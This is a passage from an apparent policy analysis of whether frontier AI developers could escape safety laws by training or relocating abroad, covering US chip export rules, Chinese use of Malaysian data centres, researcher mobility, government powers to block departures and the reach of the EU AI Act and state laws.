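The exemption for American companies matters for havens because it makes it easy for American developers to train in these five countries, but only while they remain American companies. If the exporter files the required reports, OpenAI or Google can put chips in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company cannot. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Malaysia would lose the exemption.

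India and Argentina look better placed, since the bureau dropped the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which had never been enforced. But their position is not secure, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. These threats concern Chinese access to chips, but Washington could use the same powers against a country that helped American developers avoid a safety law.

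A delay in granting a licence sets a developer back even if approval eventually comes. The record size for a single site is doubling every seven months, so a developer that waits seven months for its chips opens a site half as large relative to the record as it had planned.

### Electricity, money and political risk

The next constraint is electricity. The power figures for Colossus 2 and Nusajaya cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%. Nusajaya may therefore need as much as 700 megawatts at peak. Converge Digest reports that DayOne has secured more than a gigawatt of renewable energy supply in Malaysia and about 450 megawatts of grid capacity for a new campus on the Indonesian island of Batam.

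A large operator can evidently find this much power in Southeast Asia. But Johor has become less permissive, so a developer arriving now may not get the terms DayOne did.

Finance is a smaller obstacle for the leading developers than one might expect from the sums involved. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's spending on computing in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on its growth. The host country's effect on borrowing costs matters more. If lenders charged three percentage points more for a project in a country they consider risky, interest on a $17.9 billion site would rise by $537 million in the first year. That is about four times the $130 million used earlier as an upper estimate of a large developer's compliance costs. A company would therefore lose money by paying the premium to avoid reporting duties, though it might not if the move let it avoid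 a ban on training.

If the host government turns hostile, a data center's owner can move some of its investment elsewhere. At Epoch AI's rates, about $12 billion of Nusajaya's cost is servers and networking, which the owner could ship out if the government allowed it. The other $6 billion or so is in land, buildings and power equipment. The government could also seize the chips, and it would have most reason to do so if it could not buy its own.

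### How Chinese developers used chips they could not import

The best evidence that AI work moves to escape a rule comes from Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a developer in Beijing can use them without importing any. A company in Malaysia buys the chips and installs them in a data centre. The developer's engineers send it their code and training data, direct the training run from China, and download the finished model.

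For years, American export rules let companies sell computing to foreign customers through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that such sales were not exports, and confirmed this in 2014. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba.

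Other methods were legally doubtful or plainly illegal. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. The bureau said the licence requirement had existed since 2023. But Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that the bureau also let "bona fide operators" of data centres continue using the chips they had, without defining the term. Epoch AI also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

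The November rule restricts the rental route for all but small amounts of computing. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

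Morrison Foerster gives the limit as a "total processing performance" of 12 million, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Nusajaya has about 770 times that much computing power. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would complete just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

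Operators can't easily avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies when an operator switches existing chips to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major models, but people familiar with the company told The Business Times that this could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. If so, Moonshot must have been relying on rented foreign chips for much of its work. Z.AI, a rival, is already behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the new restrictions could delay the release until 2027. Part of the reason is that American developers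 have also become better at preventing "distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

The Chinese case shows that a developer can train a competitive model in another country while its staff stay at home. If only the training moves, T in the earlier calculation (the loss of staff who won't relocate) is close to zero.

Chinese companies' use of Malaysian data centers is weaker evidence that a developer would leave to escape a safety law. The companies went to Malaysia because the United States allowed it to have chips that it denied to China, so they were escaping a foreign government's export control rather than stricter rules at home. Their own government had good reason to tolerate this, because it wanted them to catch up with their American rivals. An American developer that trained in Johor to escape an American safety law would be defying its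 own government, which has authority over its headquarters and staff as well as its chips.

Washington's slow response is more encouraging for anyone who wants to use a haven. Four years passed between the first chip controls and the rule on renting, long enough for a developer to release eight major models at Moonshot's usual pace. A government might respond faster to evasion by its own developers, but even a brief loophole could be useful.

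### Other reasons to build abroad

American developers also have reasons to build abroad that are unrelated to AI safety. In November 2026, voters in the United States rejected data centres in a series of local ballots. Grid connections can also take several years, and a developer that expects to double its computing within a year can't easily wait that long.

A data centre's distance from its users matters less than it used to. Online games, share trading and video need data centres nearby because even milliseconds of delay affect them, but the arrival of large language models helped to bring data centres to faraway Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). Training is even less sensitive to distance because no customer is waiting for an answer.

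The November chip rule may even have made it cheaper for American developers to rent chips abroad. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace the Chinese ones they expected to lose. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, in the weeks after October. American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia, so they are obvious customers for the spare capacity.

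Still, a company that loses a vote in one American county can try another county or state. Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and others across the Midwest. The chips for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 are in Tennessee, but to get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. If so, Mississippi was a regulatory haven for the turbines.

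Data centres that companies build abroad for power or land could later make it easier to escape a safety law. A developer that already trained some of its models in Johor could move more of its work there without waiting two years for a new building. This reduces K, the cost of moving compute in the earlier formula, even though S, the saving from lighter rules, played no part in the original investment. Governments that want to know how easily developers could leave should therefore track where those developers build, whatever their stated reasons.

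### Whether a haven needs the frontier

A haven might not need the largest data centre in the world. A developer needs about 16,000 H100 equivalents to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. At Nusajaya's costs, the chips and buildings would come to roughly $500 million, and the computing equipment would need about 13 megawatts of power. Even the smallest of the Argentine projects, the 30-megawatt site in Bahía Blanca, would have enough electricity. The model would count as a frontier model under California's law, though it would fall well short of those from the leading developers, which can use far more computing.

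The gap in computing overstates the gap in ability, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing. The *AI Index Report* compares Grok 4, a large xAI model, with OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The smaller model did about as well on several benchmarks because its developers selected its training data more carefully. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. A model with fewer parameters usually needs less computing to train and run, but these comparisons don't give the total computing for each model. A good score on several benchmarks also doesn't mean that a small model can do everything a large one can.

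A simple formula shows how falling requirements would help a country with fewer chips. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every h months. A follower will then reach the leader's present ability after

lag = h × log₂(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing)

A follower with a quarter of the leader's computing must wait for two halvings. The table compares three possible followers with a leader that has all of Colossus 2. The two halving times in the table are invented. The second follower uses Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, which Epoch AI estimates has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

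| Follower's computing | Share of Colossus 2 | Lag if needs halve every 6 months | Lag if needs halve every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | 40% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 7% | 23 months | 46 months |
| 16,000 H100 equivalents | About 1% | 39 months | 78 months |

The formula assumes that leader and follower train for the same length of time and know the same methods. In practice, followers can do better than their chips suggest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese models and their competitors, much less than either figure for Horinger. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run or modify it. Chinese developers have been able to rent chips abroad and learn from the answers of American models.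 If Washington and American developers succeed in stopping both, the gap should grow.

The damage a haven for followers could do depends on the purpose of the rules it undermines. A compulsory wait might give banks and hospitals time to repair their software before AI models that can break into it become widespread. A follower eight months behind the leaders would still leave them about that long to make repairs. But if a government wanted to keep an ability out of circulation permanently, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a developer in a haven would eventually defeat that aim by training a model with the ability, even if it did so years after the leaders could have.

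An emerging economy would struggle to find customers for such a haven. Someone who wants to run a model a few months behind the frontier without its developer's supervision can already download a Chinese one. The most likely customers would be Chinese developers, who have the skills but are short of chips. Under the November rule, however, the owner of a Malaysian or Indian data centre needs an American licence to provide them with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing.

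## Whether staff and companies can leave

Renting chips abroad, as Chinese developers did in Malaysia, leaves a company's managers and staff under their own government's authority. The US government could still tell an American developer's managers in San Francisco what they may build and how to use it inside the company. To escape such a rule, the company itself would have to move abroad with enough of its researchers to keep up with its rivals.

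### Where AI researchers work

The data company Zeki uses the papers, datasets and models that AI researchers and developers produce to identify the leading ones outside China. Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to show where they live and how they move.

| Country | Leading AI researchers and developers, 2025 | Arrivals minus departures, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
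| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Brazil | 11,100 | −3.6 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 |

India comes second, but only 19% of its group have a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States. That is about 9,300 people in India and 92,600 in the United States.

America attracts far fewer newcomers than it did in 2022, when its net gain peaked at about 325 people a month. Emerging economies have not gained the people America no longer attracts. The largest gain outside America in Zeki's data was Britain's, at five people a month, and India lost more people than any other country. Most of those who would once have moved to America are apparently staying where they are, though some may have gone to China, which the data does not cover.

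Many of America's researchers came from abroad to study. NSPC Batten (2026), a policy centre at the University of Virginia, reports that international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the last decade. These researchers could in principle go home, but they have good reasons to stay near one another.

The main reasons for AI developers to stay near one another are those the economist Alfred Marshall gave in 1890 for why firms in the same trade gather in the same towns. Skilled workers go where many employers want them, employers go where the workers are, and both learn from their neighbours. A researcher in San Francisco who falls out with one AI developer can join another without moving house. Developers keep much of what they know about large training runs secret, so people learn it mainly by working with others who have done one. A developer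 that moved alone to Riyadh would lose these advantages, and its staff would have no other frontier employer nearby.

The Gulf states have tried to build a cluster of their own. The Emirates founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and offer long-term residence to specialists. The region started with little AI talent. When the now-closed think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of the top fifth of AI researchers, its Middle Eastern sample had fewer than 35 people. Lang, Zhukov and colleagues at the consultancy BCG argued in *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) that even a modest fall in the flow of talent to America could help some Gulf countries considerably.

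Saudi Arabia and the Emirates together added only about 68 people in 2025. At that pace, a frontier developer that needed 1,000 leading researchers would take nearly 15 years to hire them there, even if every one of them joined that company.

India's net loss of about 200 people a year is only 0.4% of its total, so it keeps nearly all of its researchers. The figures don't measure whether those who leave are the ones a frontier developer would most want. Any efforts India has made to bring researchers home have not yet produced a net gain.

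### How the United States could stop a company from leaving

Redwood Research's argument that frontier companies probably can't leave depends on two powers that the president can use without asking Congress.

Export controls are one way the US government could try to stop an AI company from moving abroad. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and the president can change what those rules cover. A company that shipped its own chips from Tennessee to Malaysia would be exporting them, even without selling them. American companies are currently exempt from licensing, but the government could withdraw that exemption if one of them tried to leave.

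The other is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company that left all its chips behind would still have to rent offices, open bank accounts and pay suppliers in its new country. The government could block these transactions, and Redwood Research believes it could also block the transfer of trained models. Anyone who violated either set of rules could go to prison.

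American banks, cloud companies, shipping firms and advisers would face the same penalties if they helped. A move would be hard to hide even with willing helpers, because the chips are in a few known data centres and Nvidia has developed technology that can verify a chip's location.

Redwood Research expects the US government to act even if the company moved to a friendly country such as Canada. The United States has pressed foreign banks to disclose what Americans hold with them, and it threatened sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. It could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and leaving the host country alone.

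IEEPA applies only to threats from abroad. This weakens the case for using it against a company that leaves to avoid an American safety law, because the company's dispute is with its own government. Redwood Research argues that courts have read the condition broadly, and that frontier AI outside American control would probably meet it. Courts recently ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the Act, but Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, while a freeze is an outright restriction.

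One reader who replied to Redwood Research on the forum LessWrong doubted that export law covered trained models, and suggested that a developer could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. The company would not have to move its chips, but the American government could still cut off its access by using IEEPA or by ending its policy of not treating rented computing as an export.

Another respondent said that money was the real obstacle, and put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

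### Washington's treatment of Anthropic

Redwood Research assumes that the American government would want to keep a frontier company. Two episodes in 2026 tested that assumption.

In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to AI News (2026), Amodei refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes his announcement that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

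Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) describes an export control directive that the U.S. government issued on 12 June, citing national security. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

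The June order largely settles whether export law covers models. It also shows that the government can stop many of a company's researchers from working with the company's best models without restricting its access to chips or money.

PYMNTS reported that Britain planned to give Amodei proposals for Anthropic to expand there during a visit in May, with the support of the prime minister's office. In June, Austria urged the European Union to consider hosting the company (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026). Neither country is an emerging economy, and neither was advertising weak safety rules, but they could offer Anthropic some distance from a hostile government. Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

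In March, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht explained in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* why Anthropic would turn down such offers. He called frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's chips coming into use at a single American project, while all of Europe's public supercomputers had a total of about 57,000 AI chips. The company was also preparing to go public, and a move would have meant reassuring investors again while OpenAI went first. Leicht expected the administration to retaliate if Anthropic tried to leave, and thought public invitations would only help officials portray the company as disloyal.

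Such hostility gives a company more reason to leave, but it also makes the government more likely to block the move. An administration that would bar contractors from dealing with a company over the terms of a contract would probably be willing to freeze its accounts for moving abroad.

A departure over safety rules could turn out differently, because both powers are optional. If Congress passed a compulsory waiting period over the president's objections, the president could let a developer leave by doing nothing. The chance of a block (p in the earlier inequality) therefore depends on who is president and why the company wants to leave.

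### If AI does the research

Researchers' ties to California would matter less if AI did most of their work. To use invented figures, if a developer needed 2,000 researchers to keep up with its rivals and AI took over three-quarters of their work, the company would have to persuade only 500 people to move. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, full automation of AI research is close enough that a waiting period imposed in 2027 would delay it.

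But automation would also make a developer more dependent on things that its government can control. A researcher who moves to Abu Dhabi takes her knowledge with her, but a model that does research needs a great many chips, and one order in June took two of the most capable models out of use. The 500 people still needed would presumably be the hardest to replace, and rivals would compete to hire any who did not want to move.

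Leicht argues that Anthropic believes the decisive period has begun and that it may have an advantage as AI starts to improve itself. A company that believes this will not want to lose six months to moving abroad, whatever rule it would escape. So even if automation reduces the number of people who would have to emigrate, it may not make moving more attractive.

### Growing abroad a little at a time

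A developer could avoid a confrontation by expanding abroad without announcing a departure. Leicht considers this realistic. He advises American allies to offer developers government contracts, quick permits for data centres and power plants, competitive corporate taxes, and as much freedom to train on copyrighted material as they have in America. He also advises the allies to present the result to Washington as new business for American companies. The aim is for a "sizeable minority" of the developers' computing and activity to end up in allied democracies.

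Redwood Research cites a withdrawn Biden administration rule as a sign that the government would resist even this. The rule would have required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States. Current policy fits Leicht's view better, since the November chip rule favours American companies that build abroad.

A foreign subsidiary gives an American company little protection from American rules. If Anthropic had employed Indian citizens at a laboratory in Bangalore, the June order would have immediately cut off their access to both models. A subsidiary would help only against a law that covered work done in the United States but not what American companies did abroad.

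Expanding abroad could be more useful as preparation for leaving. A developer that already had a thousand researchers and a large data centre abroad would lose much less by leaving than one that had to start from nothing. The home government would have to decide whether to object while each step still looked like ordinary business.

### Manus and the Chinese government

China has already dealt with one company that left, Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports). Manus isn't a frontier developer, and there is no sign it was trying to avoid safety rules. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December.

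China's planning agency opened a security review the following month. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the agency was concerned about data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China. In March the authorities called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing, then barred them from leaving the country. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that their former colleagues kept working in Meta's Singapore office.

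In a one-line statement on 27 April, the agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the companies to reverse it (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). By June, the start-up's early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

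Manus resumed independent operations around the start of September, still based in Singapore and with its founders in charge. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unresolved, with Tencent a possible largest shareholder.

Beijing undid Manus's sale but left its move to Singapore in place, at least for now. Although Manus had changed its legal home and closed its Chinese offices months before the review began, it was still within the Chinese government's reach. The government had no data centres to seize, but it could hold the founders. Redwood Research's account of American power focuses mainly on chips and money. A Chinese founder also has to expect pressure on people, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the case has had a chilling effect on others.

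### Threats to leave

Developers have sometimes warned governments that they might leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. The draft act might have classed general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September the company announced an office in Dublin.

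The final EU AI Act gave general-purpose models their own set of duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. This was close to what OpenAI wanted, but other American companies and the French and German governments had also pressed for lighter treatment, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's threat to stop selling in Europe contributed. OpenAI had no frontier work to move out of Europe because it was not developing its models there.

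In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's present law, SB 53, and suggested that it might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons, including that it covered only the largest models. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks after the report, and in October the state's attorney general allowed the restructuring on conditions.

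| Warning | What happened to the rule | Did the company leave? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the EU's AI Act, 2023 | Passed, with separate duties for general-purpose models | No, it opened an office in Dublin |
| OpenAI on California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | No |
| OpenAI's reported discussions about California, 2025 | State allowed the restructuring on conditions | No |

No developer left in any of these cases, but one rule ended up weaker than its first version and another failed. This fits the survey of American environmental officials, since a legislator who can't tell whether a company really plans to leave may soften a bill to be safe.

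The leading developers now ask for regulation more often than they threaten to leave because of it. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported OpenAI's change of position in September. In October Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026). A company that has asked for such a power would find it awkward to leave because of it, but its competitors have made no such commitment.

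### Who could go

An established American frontier developer is the least able to move, because nearly everything it would need to take is under American control. It could build up a foreign subsidiary much more easily, but that would do little to free it from federal law.

Researchers who resign and start a new company abroad have a much easier path, which Redwood Research discusses less. They have no chips to export and no large accounts to freeze, and they can leave their old employer's models behind. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and the American government did not object. In the LessWrong discussion, Redwood Research agrees that staff can probably go abroad but doubts that they could catch up. It also expects a mass exodus to provoke a stronger reaction than the few departures to Mistral did.

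Money would limit what such a company could build. It may be able to afford the roughly $500 million of chips and buildings needed to pass California's threshold, since investors sometimes give that much to well-known researchers. Matching the leaders would take far more. Leicht mentions a single Anthropic data centre deal worth $50 billion, nearly as much as all of Europe's venture capital in 2025.

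Founders who can go anywhere will want investors, customers and experienced colleagues nearby, and few emerging economies can offer all three. Mistral's founders chose Paris in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

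## Whether moving abroad escapes the rules of large markets

A developer that managed to leave the United States would still need customers, and many of the best-paying ones are in places with AI laws. Whether the move would free the developer from those laws depends on what makes each law apply.

### What brings a developer under a law

A law can apply because of where a company makes its product, where the company is established, or where it offers the product for sale. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad escapes a limit on factory smoke, but not a limit on the exhaust of the cars it sells at home.

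The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A developer that trained its model in Malaysia and sold access to it in Germany would therefore have the same duties as one that trained in Paris. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it starts selling, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models.

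Selling through an intermediary doesn't remove the duties. Suppose the Malaysian developer supplies its model to a Brazilian software company, which builds it into a product and sells that in Europe. The law firm Freshfields explains that the developer generally still counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out such use. If it has, the company further down the chain takes on the provider's role, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

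New York's RAISE Act can apply to a model because of where it is developed or where it is sold. Morrison Foerster says the Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York State". A model trained in Malaysia and sold to New Yorkers is deployed in the state, so the Act covers it.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is less explicit about where it applies. It defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing used in training, without naming a place. Its opening digest describes an older law on training data, which covers systems "made publicly available to Californians for use", but SB 53's main definitions have no such phrase. Read literally, they would include every large developer in the world, but American courts presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct wholly outside it. A foreign developer that sold its model to Californians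 would very probably have to comply, while one with no customers, staff or computers in the state probably would not.

American states can also set conditions on how a company makes a product elsewhere. California, which gets nearly all its pork from other states, bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in very small pens. Pork producers challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. A state could similarly try to ban sales of an AI model whose developer had skipped a safety test during training, though federal law or a trade agreement might block such a ban.

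A developer that moved its training to a middle-income country but kept its customers in Europe, New York and California would still have most of its duties under present laws. It could escape those duties only by giving up the customers in those places.

### What those customers are worth

Few frontier developers publish the figures needed to say how much that would cost, but Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public have produced some. Its revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. About a third came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That makes roughly $3.1 billion from the United States and $1.5 billion from elsewhere. Neither report gives separate figures for Europe or California.

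Alphabet, Google's parent, reported earning 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but most of its revenue came from advertising.

These figures suggest that an American developer could survive losing the European market but would find it very hard to survive losing the American one. Europe therefore has less leverage over developers than the United States does, although its law is currently stricter.

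Anthropic also depends on a few large companies for sales. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and about 47% of its sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google. A regulator that couldn't collect a fine from a developer in Malaysia could still order Amazon to stop offering that developer's model.

### The case for a California effect

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the European version of the California effect the "Brussels effect". She argued that the EU can set rules for the world when it has a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them, when the rules protect consumers who will not move away, and when companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate one for Europe.

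The last condition matters most for AI, and it holds for some duties much better than for others. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model will not usually train a separate one for Europe. If it tests the model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, the results apply in any country. But a filter that blocks certain answers is easy to turn on in one country and off in another. Market-access rules are therefore likely to spread testing and documentation more reliably than limits on what a chatbot may say.

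Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case that the EU's AI Act, then only a proposal, would affect AI outside Europe. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They expected both for parts of the Act, and thought Europe would have more influence than the United States or China.

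As predicted, governments have copied parts of the Act. Vietnam did so in its AI law, for example, and Kenya and Ethiopia did so in their bills. The evidence is more mixed for frontier models, because the American states wrote their own, lighter version. New York then aligned its law with California's partly by cutting its maximum penalties, so aligning laws can weaken them as well as strengthen them.

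It is harder to tell whether the Act has changed what developers do outside Europe. The leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the Act's duties began, so the fact that they still do so everywhere is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Some developers have also resisted. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show by other means that it does.

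In 2026 the EU weakened its example to other governments by amending the AI Act to postpone most duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. A government elsewhere that had copied those rules on the original timetable would have had them in force before the EU did. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

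Enforcement of those duties began on schedule on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers. Some questions covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others covered copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

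In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the EU had not previously threatened a recall over particular incidents. A threat and some letters are a modest start, but they show that the EU is prepared to use the law against American companies despite American pressure for lighter rules.

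### How companies can resist

A company that dislikes a large market's rules can sell a different version there, withhold the product, or press the government to change the rules.

Meta has combined the first two. Its licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from 2025, does not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the models directly, though they may use products that others have built with them. Withholding a model costs Meta less than it would cost Anthropic, because Meta earns its money from advertising and gives the model away.

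A company that sells its models usually makes more money by staying in a large market and complying with its rules than by leaving. Suppose Europe supplied half of Anthropic's revenue from outside the United States, or about $770 million in 2025. If complying with the AI Act cost 1.3% of the company's total revenue, the share used earlier as a comparison with pollution control, it would cost about $60 million, or 8% of European sales. Anthropic would do better to comply as long as its margin on those sales, before compliance costs, was above 8%.

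A European rule that held back every new model for three months could change the answer. A developer might then release its models elsewhere first and in Europe later. The rule would protect Europeans as intended, but it would not change how the company treated anyone else.

Lobbying threatens the California effect more than withdrawal does, because it can remove the strict rule altogether. Developers can argue that strict rules help foreign competitors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. A prospectus has to list risks of every kind, so this warning is not a request for weaker rules. A market-access rule partly addresses the concern about competition, because foreign competitors must also follow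 it to sell in the same market.

### A model sold in Europe

How strongly these laws bind a developer in a haven depends on what the developer does with its model. The table compares three developers that all train in Malaysia.

| What the developer does with the model | EU AI Act | California and New York | Main difficulty for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells it in Europe and America | Applies in full | Apply, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Checking what happened during training |
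| Uses it only inside the company, in Malaysia | Doubtful without some link to Europe | New York's does not apply; California's is unclear | Finding out that the model exists |
| Publishes it for anyone to download | Applies, and in full above 10²⁵ operations | Probably apply, but mostly with light duties for a small developer | Getting copies back |

A developer that sells in Europe has the most to lose by ignoring the EU AI Act. If its model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. The developer must then meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

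A company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue could face a fine of up to $138 million, which might be difficult to collect if the company kept no assets in Europe. But the Commission can also restrict sales, and the cloud companies and businesses that resell the model have plenty of assets there. Restricting market access therefore works better than fines against a developer abroad.

Rules about how a developer trained its model are harder to enforce from abroad. The EU's AI Office can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, wherever it came from. But it needs documents, and possibly a visit, to learn whether the developer guarded the weights well during training or hid an accident. Foreign drug regulators had the same trouble with clinical trials in India.

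### A model used only inside the company

A developer might instead keep its most capable model in-house for AI research in Malaysia and sell Europeans only a weaker model that meets every rule. Such internal deployment matters because an AI that speeds up AI research could make the developer's next models far more capable before anyone outside the company knew.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant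 obligations", but does not specify which obligations are relevant to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Under the Commission's guidance, a model counts as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. This would include a model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes. It might also include a model that designs the company's next model, since the next model will be a product, but that stretches the wording. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

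Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the fullest argument that the Act does apply. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, finds four routes in Article 2. A developer might fall under the Act by

- putting an AI system into service for its own use in the EU,
- making the system available for business use on the EU market, including in its own business,
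- having staff in the EU who use it, or
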